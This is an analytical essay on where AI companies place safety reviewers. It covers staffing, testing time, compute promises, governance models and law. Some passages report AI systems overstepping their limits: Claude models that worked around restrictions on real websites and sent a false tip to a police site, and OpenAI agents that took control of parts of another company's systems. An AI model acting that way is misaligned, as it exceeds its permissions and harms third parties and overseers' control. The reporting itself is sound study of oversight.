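Robinson explained his decision in an essay in The Atlantic. Under what it calls iterative deployment, OpenAI releases products, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. Robinson argued that this "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are getting bigger as AI becomes more capable. He thought AI companies needed the kind of care taken at nuclear power stations, and that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety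 Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which relies on TechCrunch's reporting, says he gave the Hugging Face incident as an example.

OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices. This doesn't really address Robinson's objection. He accepts that OpenAI improves its safeguards after each failure, but argues that some failures will be too serious to learn from in this way.

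David Robinson, a former safety lead at OpenAI, told NPR that the "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). He was not blaming the loss of any one team. If he is right, restoring Superalignment or giving Preparedness a new head would help only a little, because staff on those teams would face the same launch dates. Other employees may see the company differently, and people who resign in protest are more likely to be unhappy with it than those who stay. Still, Leike made a similar criticism two years earlier, and the two men did different jobs under different managers.

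### Anthropic's unintended actions

After the July incident, Anthropic and Meta also said that their AI systems had got out of control, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. On 9 October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which described how its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including sites run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping.

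In one July incident, a Claude model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked the tip as spam. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called unacceptable. The company described the overall impact of the incidents as minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal tests.

Anthropic is a useful comparison because, unlike OpenAI, it is not known to have closed a series of safety teams. It also had a fairly elaborate review structure, with regular Risk Reports and a final decision by two executives. But that structure is meant for decisions about developing and releasing models. A routine test in which a model can fill in a form on a public website could easily take place without anyone involved in those reviews hearing about it.

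OpenAI discovered what was happening in July, a little over two months after the first message between agents, and Anthropic took about as long. OpenAI's delay looks worse because its staff had noticed parts of the problem along the way, whereas one false tip among thousands of harmless actions is hard to spot. The harm was also very different, since OpenAI's agents took control of parts of another company's systems.

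We can't tell from two companies whether keeping safety teams together prevents serious incidents. The companies used different models and tests, and the public knows only about the incidents they found and chose to report. A company that searches its records more thoroughly will find more incidents, so it may look more careless than one that hardly searches.

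## Does it matter whom the reviewers report to?

Reporting lines probably matter, because a manager who wants a product released has little reason to promote the person who delays it. But reviewers can work so far from a product that they never hear about its problems. AI companies don't agree on where reviewers belong. In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under an executive who was also responsible for research. A few weeks later, Google reportedly prepared to move a responsibility team out of its AI laboratory.

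### Four parts of independence

A company commits itself to little by calling its reviewers independent, so it is more useful to ask who sets their budget and pay, who can dismiss them, whether they can reach the board, and whether they may publish. Someone with access to the company's records could check all four.

Whoever controls reviewers' budget and pay can weaken them without overruling them. A reviewer whose bonus depends on a launch date can tell what her manager wants without being threatened. A team that can't afford to hire a child psychologist may miss a problem, even if it would have been free to report it.

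Companies can get rid of reviewers without firing anyone, by splitting up the review team, moving it or leaving posts empty. A rule against dismissing reviewers for their findings therefore protects them less if a manager can dissolve the whole team a month later.

A route to the board matters most when reviewers disagree with their own boss. If Google's Bard reviewers had been able to send the board their original recommendation, someone on the board would at least have known that the reviewers and the head of their team disagreed.

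Publishing findings lets outsiders judge the reviewers' work and the company's response. It can also cause conflict, as it did when Google and Timnit Gebru clashed over a research paper. Companies have good reason to keep some findings secret, such as a method for getting a model to help build a weapon. But a team could safely publish how many changes it recommended and how many the company made.

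The table shows the usual arrangements. Individual companies differ.

| Reviewer | Who sets budget and pay | Who can dismiss them | Route to the board | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded reviewer | The product manager | The product manager | Usually none | With the company's permission |
| Ethics team in a product or research division | The head of that division | The head of that division | Through the head of the division | With permission, though research divisions publish more |
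| Ethics team in a legal or policy department | The head of that department | The head of that department | Through the head of the department | With permission |
| Internal audit | The board or its audit committee approves them | The board or its audit committee | Direct | Rarely; its reports go to the board |
| Outside auditor | The company pays a fee under a contract | The company can hire another firm next time | Depends on the contract or the law | Depends on the contract or the law |

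No reviewer in the table is independent in every respect. Even an outside auditor may want the company's business again next year.

### What distance costs

Reporting outside the product team protects reviewers' judgement because the people they criticise don't control their careers. It can also cut them off from plans and unreleased models. Product staff share a lot of information informally, in meetings and at lunch, and they may share less with someone from another department who could hold up their launch.

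Suppose, using invented numbers, that an embedded reviewer learns of 80 of a product's 100 problems but reports only 40 to senior managers, because her own manager decides her bonus. A reviewer in another department who reports 90 per cent of what he finds would have to find at least 45 problems to do better. Putting the reviewer in another department therefore helps only if the gain in candour outweighs the loss of information.

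A company can avoid some of this trade-off between knowing about problems and being free to report them by separating where reviewers work from who manages them. For example, a reviewer can sit with the engineers and attend their meetings while a head of risk sets her pay. The company's rules can also guarantee reviewers a test copy of every model by a certain date, whether or not the engineers like them. This arrangement costs more, and reviewers may still come to see things as the engineers do.

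### Google moves a team towards its lobbyists

In late August 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Google would move a responsibility team of about 90 people from Google DeepMind to its global affairs division, which also handles lobbying and public policy. The newspaper had seen an internal email and message board discussions, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. The team tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied how chatbots affect people psychologically.

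Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team into the unit that runs* (2026) reports that some members of the team told their managers they feared the move would make their research less independent and threats harder to detect. They also said they expected to see less of the Gemini developers' work, which would make it harder to know what to study. Several asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, and Google refused.

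Google denied that the change would affect its safety programmes. It said many of its teams worked on AI safety and responsibility, and that bringing them closer together would give them more influence on the safety of its models and products.

Google's argument was reasonable. Its trust and safety department, which took over most of the Responsible Innovation team in 2024, was already in global affairs, and two groups that test the same models can duplicate each other's work or apply different standards. But Google had argued nearly the opposite two years earlier, when Pichai told staff in an April 2024 note, *Building for our AI future*, that the company was moving responsible-AI teams from its research division into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled".

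| Date | Team | Where Google moved it | Google's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Responsible Innovation | A compliance office in global affairs | More centralised governance |
| January 2024 | Most of Responsible Innovation | Trust and safety, also in global affairs | To put responsible AI at the centre of that department's work |
| April 2024 | Responsible-AI teams in Google Research | Google DeepMind | Closer to where staff build the models |
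| Early September 2026, as planned | DeepMind's responsibility team | Global affairs | Closer to Google's other responsibility teams |

It is unclear how many of the people who joined DeepMind in 2024 were on the team in 2026. Each of Google's reasons makes sense on its own, but a company can nearly always describe a reorganisation as bringing reviewers closer to somebody. Whom the reviewers are moving away from matters more.

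The plan for the 2026 move followed a change of leadership at DeepMind. On 5 August, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and DeepMind's co-founder, Demis Hassabis, announced that Hassabis would give up DeepMind's daily management and become its chair. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over, reporting to Pichai, and became responsible for Gemini's development, frontier research and the Gemini app. Staff in London wondered whether Google was shifting power to its Californian headquarters, according to Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026). The plan for the responsibility team became public three weeks after the announcement, and DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) describes it as part of a wider reorganisation in early September.

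If the team had stayed, its managers would ultimately have answered to the executive who had to get Gemini models out on time. Leaving DeepMind removes that conflict of interest but creates another. A division that tells governments Google's models are safe may not welcome a study finding that chatbots harm some of their users, and might ask the team to soften the study or work on something else. But such a division also cares about laws and investigations, and ethics staff at American companies have told researchers that legal arguments persuade product teams better than anything else. The team could therefore gain influence on matters that worry Google's lawyers and lose it on the rest.

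Google had already tried this reporting line with Responsible Innovation, with mixed results. According to Wired's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, that team stopped the release of image generators and voice software that could have made deepfakes. When Google moved the team into global affairs in 2022, some members feared the move would bias their work. The team's head worked outside the product group when she overruled the Bard reviewers, so separating her from the people building the chatbot was not enough to protect the reviewers' advice.

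Losing access to models is probably the greater risk for the 2026 team. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, testers need it before release, ideally without some of its safeguards. The forum that approves model releases is in DeepMind, so the testers would also be outside the organisation that makes the decision. The move would do little damage if a firm rule gives them each model well before the forum meets, but much more if their access has depended on colleagues' goodwill.

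Nearly everything known about the staff's objections comes from one newspaper report, which other outlets repeated. The objectors were predicting the effects of the transfer, and staff often dislike reorganisations. Google planned the transfer for early September, but three months later neither the company nor the team's members seem to have said publicly how it went. Google could settle much of the argument by saying how early the team now receives each model and how that compares with before.

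### The three lines model

Banks had to decide where to place reviewers long before AI developers did. Many use the three lines model, which divides responsibility for risk among managers, specialists and auditors.

- Managers who run a business own its risks. They have to find those risks and reduce them, as well as deliver the product.
- Specialists, such as risk, legal and security staff, help the managers and also monitor and challenge them.
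- Internal auditors check whether the managers and specialists are doing their jobs. They report to the board and take no part in running the business.

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies the model to AI developers. The risks would be owned by the manager of each AI product at a large technology company, or by the senior researcher leading a project at a research laboratory. Responsibility would rise through middle managers to the executive in charge of products or research, such as the chief technology officer. The owners would have to tell the board how large the risks were and whether their precautions were working. A chief risk officer would report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee.

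A dedicated ethics team fits best among the specialists. Its members can help a product manager solve a problem, but the manager remains responsible if nobody solves it. If the product manager decides an embedded reviewer's pay, that reviewer in practice belongs with the managers, whatever her job title. A company that breaks up its ethics team and places everyone in product groups therefore moves people who could challenge how a risk is managed into the job of managing it.

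The product manager for the chatbot that remembers its users' moods would have to consider whether lonely people might come to depend on it. An ethics specialist could say that the manager's test was too short, and take the disagreement to the chief risk officer. Internal auditors, who wouldn't need to know much about loneliness, would later check whether the specialist saw the feature in time, whether anyone answered her objection, and whether the board heard about it.

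Gomez and colleagues trace the internal audit profession to the 1930s, while the three lines model, which includes internal audit, probably appeared around 2000. The model became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–08, when regulators blamed poor risk management for some of the losses. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75 per cent of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. In a 2021 survey of 415 chief auditors in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, the figure was 88 per cent, and 96 per cent among financial institutions.

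The large American technology companies did not appear to use the model when Schuett looked in 2022, although they all seemed to have internal auditors. AI developers do pay outsiders to test their systems. Gomez and colleagues cite METR; Apollo Research, which has tested AI models for deception; and Irregular, which tests AI models' hacking abilities. But a firm that tests an AI system may learn nothing about whether the developer's managers ignored their own staff.

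The model has well-known weaknesses. Managers may earn more by taking risks than by reducing them. Specialists can grow too close to the people they oversee, or know too little to challenge them, and may not realise that they see only what managers choose to show them. Everyone may also be less careful because somebody else is supposed to be checking. Critics of the model say that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". AI developers have had the same problem with distributed review, and giving three groups different names isn't enough to solve it.

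There is also no good evidence that the whole model works. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether companies that use it reduce their risks more than companies that don't. Some studies support internal audit by itself. In one, 37 chief auditors at multinational companies in Germany helped researchers compare audited and unaudited units of the same company. Managers of the audited units thought their risks had fallen more. Comparing units within a company is a strength of the study, but managers' impressions of risk are a poor substitute for counting losses, especially when an auditor has just told the managers to improve.

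In his later paper on internal audit, Schuett expects auditors to help AI developers by finding precautions that don't work, giving the board a more accurate picture of the risks, and hearing from whistleblowers. He also accepts that they slow a company down, that senior managers can capture them, and that much depends on individual auditors noticing what is wrong. Capture is a risk because auditors formally work for the board but see the chief executive far more often, and may hope for a management job later.

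### Risk officers in banks

The closest thing to a test of reviewers' independence comes from banking, where researchers can compare many companies and measure their losses.

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), the economists Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli studied just over 70 of the largest listed bank holding companies in the United States, using data from 1995 to 2010. They scored each bank yearly on the strength and independence of its risk staff. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive, was among its five best-paid people and was paid well relative to the chief executive. It also scored higher if the board's risk committee met often and included someone with experience in finance.

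Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and better profits during it. They also had lower tail risk, which Ellul and Yerramilli measured by how far a bank's shares fell on its worst days. Over the whole period, a high score one year tended to be followed by lower tail risk the next. This makes it less likely that banks strengthened their risk staff only after things had gone well. But a cautious chief executive may both hire a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans, in which case the chief executive's caution could explain the results.

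Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid looked more directly at the reporting line. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (2012) compares how American banks performed during the crisis of 2007 and 2008, measured by share returns and by profits relative to shareholders' capital. Banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board did significantly better than those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. The usual signs of good governance, such as a board with many independent members, were mostly unrelated to performance or associated with worse results.

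The two studies lend some support to giving AI reviewers rank and access to the board. Aebi and colleagues' result is especially relevant because it separates having a risk officer from whom that officer reports to. It covers only one crisis, though, and banks that chose an unusual reporting line may have differed in other ways.

A larger obstacle to applying these results to AI is that banks and AI developers have different incentives. A bank that makes bad loans loses its own money, so its shareholders benefit when a risk officer stops them. If a chatbot makes lonely people lonelier, most of the harm falls on the users, and the company may even earn more. An AI developer's board could therefore have less reason than a bank's board to act on a reviewer's warning, even if it hears the warning in full. Banks also have decades of data on how often borrowers fail to repay, while an AI reviewer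 often has to warn about something that hasn't happened yet.

### Giving someone responsibility for diversity

Researchers have also studied whether companies make more progress on a social goal when somebody is responsible for it. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), by the sociologists Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly, covers 708 private workplaces in the United States from 1971 to 2002. Employers had to report the race and sex of their staff to the government every year. The sociologists combined those reports with a survey of when each workplace had introduced various diversity measures, so they could see how the race and sex of its managers changed afterwards.

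Diversity training, and grading managers on their diversity efforts, did little to increase the share of white women, Black women and Black men in management. Making someone responsible for diversity worked better. Appointing full-time diversity staff raised the odds that a manager came from one of these groups by roughly 10 to 15 per cent, depending on the group, and a diversity committee raised them by about 12 to 27 per cent. Training and other programmes also worked better in workplaces that had put someone in charge.

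This supports the idea that a shared responsibility needs an owner, but it doesn't show that the owner has to be a full-time team. The committees did about as well as the full-time staff, or better. Their members often came from different departments and could change how those departments hired and promoted.

This result may not apply to AI developers. A diversity committee or the government could count a company's managers each year and see whether the numbers had changed. Nobody has a similar count of people who depend too much on a chatbot, so a committee responsible for that problem could meet for years without knowing whether it was achieving anything. The study also compared workplaces with and without someone in charge, but didn't test whether it mattered whom that person reported to.

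### Two views of privacy officers

Privacy officers are perhaps the most similar to AI ethics staff, since they work at many of the same companies and review the same products. Scholars disagree about how much privacy officers achieve.

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan took a more hopeful view in *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011). They interviewed nine chief privacy officers whom others in the field regarded as leaders. These officers held senior positions and treated privacy as a matter of customers' trust, going beyond what the law required. Vague laws helped them, because executives could not be sure what a regulator would punish and needed an expert to guess. The officers placed privacy staff in business units to influence products early. Bamberger and Mulligan's book *Privacy on the Ground* (2015) extended the research to four European countries.

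By contrast, the legal scholar Ari Waldman found that engineers and other technologists lower in the company hierarchy tended to have a narrow idea of privacy, such as keeping data secure or telling users about its collection, and that it barely affected their designs. His study, *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), also covered lawyers who wrote privacy notices. In later work, he argued that many privacy programmes produced forms and policies that looked like compliance but changed little.

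Both accounts could be accurate. Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed the best privacy officers they could find about their work, while Waldman spoke to people who were supposed to carry out such officers' policies. A privacy officer may have influence with the chief executive without knowing what the engineers are deciding. If so, raising a reviewer's rank would solve only part of the problem, and the company would also need someone who attends the engineers' meetings.

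The comparison with privacy officers probably makes the position of ethics staff look stronger than it is. Privacy officers can point to specific laws, and a company that loses customers' data often has to announce it. Much of an ethics team's work concerns harms that no law covers and that a company can keep quiet about. Waldman found that privacy hardly influenced designs even with laws behind it, so an ethics team may need more than good access to executives.

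### What the law requires

None of the main European or American rules for advanced AI requires a company to have a dedicated ethics or safety team. Some require a company to make particular people responsible, but still let it choose between a team and distributed review.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes furthest. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed it. Meta refused. The safety chapter applies to the most capable models and asks signatories to assign four responsibilities:

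- overseeing how the company handles severe risks, for example through a committee of the board;
- owning those risks, which falls to executives who run the relevant parts of the business;
- supporting and monitoring the risk owners, for example through a chief risk officer;
- giving the board assurance that the precautions work, for example through a head of internal audit.

This is close to the three lines model with the board added. The executive who monitors the risk owners should not also run activities that create the risk, such as research or product development. OpenAI put its safety teams under a vice president of research and safety, which fits poorly with this separation, although another executive outside research could do the monitoring. Signatories must also give the responsible people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The code doesn't set minimum amounts,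 so a company and a regulator could disagree about whether five people are enough.

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, the internal governance they use to make sure staff carry out their safety procedures. Developers choose that governance themselves, but they must publish any important change to the framework, with their reasons, within 30 days. This makes it harder for a company to dissolve a review team quietly, but only if its framework names the team.

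SB 53 does more for individual reviewers. It forbids developers to retaliate against employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when those employees report a serious danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports, and tell their officers and board members about the reports at least every three months. This gives staff a route to the board that doesn't depend on their manager, but only for catastrophic risks. An employee who thinks a hiring tool is unfair to women would have to rely on other laws.

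From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, is the first in any state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

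| Rules | Who must be responsible inside the company | Outside check | Dedicated team required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Named people or bodies for oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance | The European Commission enforces the AI Act; signatories use outside assurance where appropriate | No |
| California, SB 53 | The developer decides and publishes its governance arrangements | Incident reports to the state; penalties for breaking the published framework | No |
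| New York, RAISE Act | The developer publishes a safety framework | Incident reports within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Broadly similar to California and New York | Yearly independent audits from 2028 | No |

China goes further in one respect, since it requires an ethics committee for certain research, but a committee is not a full-time team either.

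The Illinois audits could make internal reviewers more powerful, because managers may take a warning more seriously if an outsider will later ask what they did about it. The effect will depend largely on whether auditors read the reviewers' original advice or only the final documents that management approved. In the Bard case, auditors would have gotten quite different accounts from the two.

European data protection law protects a reviewer's independence more directly. Companies that monitor people on a large scale, or process a lot of sensitive data, must appoint a data protection officer. The company must give the officer enough resources and access to its data processing, and may not dictate the officer's conclusions or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing the job. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management. These rules cover three of the four parts of independence,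 all except the freedom to publish. The law requires only one officer, who may work part-time or for an outside firm, so lawmakers could give AI reviewers the same protection without requiring companies to set up a team.

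## How much do staff, time and computing power limit review?

Reviewers at AI developers are usually short of staff and time, and at least one well-known team couldn't get the computing power its company had publicly promised. These shortages limit what reviewers can find, but they explain much less about how managers respond, since companies have ignored warnings that took very few people to produce.

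### Counting the staff

In her Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 per cent, according to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*. Mentat warns that the tally doesn't define "safety", although researchers, red teams, moderators and policy staff do very different jobs.

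The table gives some other counts and the people each one includes. The OpenAI counts come from Kahn (2024), *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, and from Zico Kolter's court testimony. The xAI count comes from *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, by Washington Post reporters Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin.

| Company and date | People | Who is in the count | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
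| Microsoft, end of 2023 | More than 400, over half of them full-time | Everyone who works on responsible AI, even part-time | At most 4% of AI staff, by an outside estimate |
| OpenAI, May 2024 | About 25 | The Superalignment team only | Not known |
| xAI, most of 2025 | Two or three | The AI safety team | Not known |
| OpenAI, 2026 | About 200 | All safety groups | About 4% |
| Google DeepMind, August 2026 | About 90 | One responsibility team | Not known |

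OpenAI's share is based on a workforce of roughly 4,500, the figure in The Information's July 2026 chart of OpenAI's leaders. OpenAI's first row covers one research team and its second covers the whole company, so the eightfold difference between them does not show growth. Siddiqui and colleagues use another definition, writing that OpenAI and other rivals had dozens of people on teams similar to xAI's.

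A company can choose to report whichever staff count looks most favorable. When Microsoft closed its Ethics and Society team, it told Platformer that it had increased the number of people accountable for its AI principles across its product teams and its Office of Responsible AI. That may well have been true, but a company-wide total would not show that the members of Ethics and Society who remained after the cuts of October 2022 had found it hard to carry out their plans.

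Counting safety staff broadly also hides the loss of specialists. Fortune (2024) named eight researchers who had left OpenAI, in addition to Superalignment's two leaders, in an article about departures among staff working on the safety of human-level AI. Those ten departures would be 5 per cent of a safety staff of 200, but 40 per cent of a specialist team of 25.

The safety staff's share of the workforce can fall without anyone leaving. Tetley (2026) reports in *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says* that the company planned to reach that size by the end of 2026. If the workforce doubled and the safety staff stayed at 200, their share would drop from 4.4 to 2.2 per cent. The effect on review would depend on how much new work the extra employees created for reviewers.

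The number of products per reviewer is therefore more informative than the share of staff. Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026. If 200 full-time reviewers had done nothing else, each would have reviewed 12 or 13, with a little under four weeks per review. The real figure could be very different, because responsible-AI staff also write rules and build tools, and product teams do part of the review themselves.

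### Understaffed teams

Studies in Deng and colleagues' 2026 review often describe responsible-AI teams as severely understaffed. The teams are particularly short of designers, policy specialists and people who work directly with users, and those in these roles have little job security. Companies assign engineers and data scientists to building models first. Some studies from 2024 and 2025 report new dedicated posts, but responsible-AI staff still see a large gap between their own teams and those developing AI.

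The people who remain often work beyond their official roles to keep reviews going, which many of the studies identify as a major cause of burnout. Some colleagues see this and choose work with better resources, leaving the team even more short-staffed.

Most departments would probably tell a researcher they need more staff, so these complaints don't show how much review suffers. Accounts of particular tasks are better evidence. In two of the studies, teams couldn't get the outside experts they wanted to help evaluate a model, because the budget was too small and the experts weren't free in time. A team reviewing the chatbot that remembers its users' moods would have the same problem if the only psychologist it could afford wasn't free until a month after launch.

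Hiring more people won't help much if they lack the necessary skills. Studies of finance, recruitment and healthcare found that companies formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it. In another study, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding what the measures meant, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. Generative AI seems to have widened this skills gap, since staff now have to judge open-ended answers as well as simple predictions.

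Limited resources restrict review more at startups than at large companies, according to six of the studies. In one from 2021, people at startups and small businesses recognised that they should test for bias but put the company's survival first, while large companies had dedicated teams. This is some evidence that money affects review, though a small business struggling to survive has little in common with an AI startup that can hire some of the world's most sought-after engineers.

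### From six months to a few days

In April 2025, testers complained that OpenAI was rushing out its technology without enough safeguards, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025). *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) recounts that eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to evaluate models. One current tester called the change "reckless". City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some researchers thought the company no longer rigorously tested whether its models could help with biological weapons.

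These accounts all repeat a single newspaper report, so they don't corroborate it. The comparison with earlier models is also less precise than it looks, because the available figures measure different things. The figure for o3, a model OpenAI was about to release, comes from The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

| OpenAI model | Time before release | What the figure covers |
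|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | Six months | Safety testing as a whole |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | About two and a half months | Red teaming |
| o3, 2025 | Days | The time testers said they had |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | A little over a month | Access for four outside red-teaming firms |
| Astra, September 2026 | 27 days | From OpenAI's warning that the model might be Critical to its release |

Outside testers had longer with GPT-5.6 than the Financial Times' sources described for o3, but nothing suggests OpenAI has gone back to six months of testing. Astra's 27 days are a minimum, because OpenAI must have done some testing before it issued the warning. Neither 2026 figure measures the hours spent testing.

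The usual defence of shorter testing is that automated tests now do more in less time. This has some merit, since software can send a model far more requests than people can. A month of testing in 2026 may cover more than several months did in 2023.

But automated tests measure only what someone has already thought to measure, and they can't speed up a laboratory study. Their results may also be out of date by launch. *OpenAI Prioritizes Speed Over Safety in AI Race*, Borgmann's short summary of the Financial Times report, says that OpenAI often tested earlier versions instead of the final model.

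Faster tests also don't make repairs faster. Suppose a team needs five days to test a model and another five to fix what it finds, so it can complete three rounds in 30 days. If software cuts testing to half a day, the team can complete five rounds. But if launch is only five days away, the team will learn about the failures on the first day and still not have time to finish fixing them.

Reviewers outside the big AI laboratories have similar trouble. The practitioners in Deng and colleagues' review often had to work to timetables set by product teams. Some said they could do only a superficial check for bias, although they knew how to do a deeper one.

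More time would not have prevented every failure. OpenAI released its flattering update to GPT-4o 13 days after the Financial Times report. The company had no test for flattery, so another month of the same tests would probably have produced the same good scores.

### The promised fifth of OpenAI's computing power

Testing a large model, or doing research on how to control one, takes time on the expensive chips that train and run AI systems. When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". (Compute is the industry's word for computing power.)

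The team never got close to that, about half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn. OpenAI gave it much less computing power through the normal budget, which the company revised every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between budget meetings, but executives routinely refused Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, a vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's questions.

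One of the sources said OpenAI had never explained how it would calculate the 20 per cent. The source gave three possible readings. In the table, 100 units stand for a year's use of all the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

| Reading of the promise | Units in the first year | Units after four years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 80 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 20 |
| 1% or 2% a year at first, and most of it in the fourth year | 1 or 2 | 20 |

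According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team had received only around 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware. If that is a percentage of the same total, OpenAI was keeping its promise on the least generous reading and breaking it on the other two. But even the least generous reading depended on the team lasting into a fourth year, and OpenAI closed it after ten months.

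Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. But they agreed that the team was short of computing power, and Jan Leike, the team's co-leader, said publicly when he resigned that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". Five sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, including the team's other leader, Ilya Sutskever, briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive, but another said the team had been short from the start.

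Several sources also said that Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments about computing power. He never came back to work after Altman returned. So the team's access to computing power depended more on one executive's standing than on a public promise or the importance of its mission, and the team had no way to enforce the promise once he lost that standing.

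Despite the shortage of computing power, the Superalignment team published experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one. One source said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas. The team did long-term research and didn't review products, so its experience is only indirect evidence about reviewers such as red teams, who may work to launch dates that managers care about.

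After Leike's resignation, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's approach to safety would include a "very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. They put more weight on testing models under development than on theories about controlling later ones. OpenAI has since put a lot of computing power into that kind of work, including the monitors it described after the Hugging Face break-in. Companies may find it easier to pay for computing that protects a system they use now than for safety research that might help in five years.

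Such promises would be easier to check if developers regularly published how they allocate computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report this allocation, and includes a snapshot of the company's own. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators monitor the figures from inside the company. The reports would be most useful for review if they separated safety work from product development and defined both the same way every year.

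### Publications as a measure of effort

Research output is easier to measure than staff or computing power. An analysis of more than 6 million peer-reviewed articles and 32 million patent citations found that most AI firms did little or no research on the ethical, social and legal aspects of AI. The leading firms published much less of this research than conventional AI research.

*How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, a newer count from January 2026, compares the share of safety work in publications by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It finds that OpenAI does better than its reputation suggests and has been improving. But the count uses company blogs for OpenAI and Anthropic and an index of papers for DeepMind, and an index will include many papers that a company would not put on its front page. The differences between the companies are also small enough that chance could explain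 some of them.

A company's publications are better evidence of its research than of its review, since its reviewers could test every product without the company publishing anything, and its product teams might never read its excellent papers on fairness.

### Grok's edited photographs

In December 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI added image-editing tools from its chatbot, Grok, to the social network X. Anyone with an account could alter photos of real people, and many users asked Grok to undress women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors.

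The tiny size of xAI's safety team does not seem to explain the problem. Siddiqui and colleagues, who spoke to more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, report that the team's task was to prevent major harms such as users building cyberweapons. A small group of senior leaders handled other important parts of safety, and three of them announced in early December that they were leaving. So just before the problem became much worse, the company lost people who might have dealt with it.

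Safety teams at X had repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities, possibly illegally. They also struggled to find out which team at xAI to contact. Users had complained too, and a June 2025 post about the problem got more than 27 million views.

The lack of staff still did some harm. X's filters found child abuse material mostly by comparing images with a database of known ones, so they would not automatically catch a newly edited photo. A larger team might have built a better filter before launch. Hiring moderators afterwards would have been a poor substitute. Three million sexualised images in 11 days is about 270,000 a day, and a moderator who checked one every ten seconds for eight hours would get through 2,880. X would have needed about 95 moderators just to look at those images, assuming something had already separated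 them from the rest.

Managers' priorities probably mattered more. Musk wanted Grok to be more popular and had championed "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spent talking to it. xAI at first told several teams to skip sexual material so that Grok would not learn to produce it, but had relaxed this rule by summer 2025. One person who worked on the image generator estimated that Grok had complied with about 90 per cent of requests to undress someone since that spring.

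The company's response also suggests that staffing was not the main obstacle. On 14 January, it announced measures to stop Grok's account on X from editing images of real people in revealing clothing, as reported in Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). The Post found that Americans could still make such images in the Grok app. But X acted about two weeks after the flood of images began, while several regulators were investigating and before xAI started recruiting heavily for its safety team.

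Musk and xAI did not respond to the Post's questions, so this account comes mostly from former employees. It shows that management received the warnings, but not why management failed to act on them.

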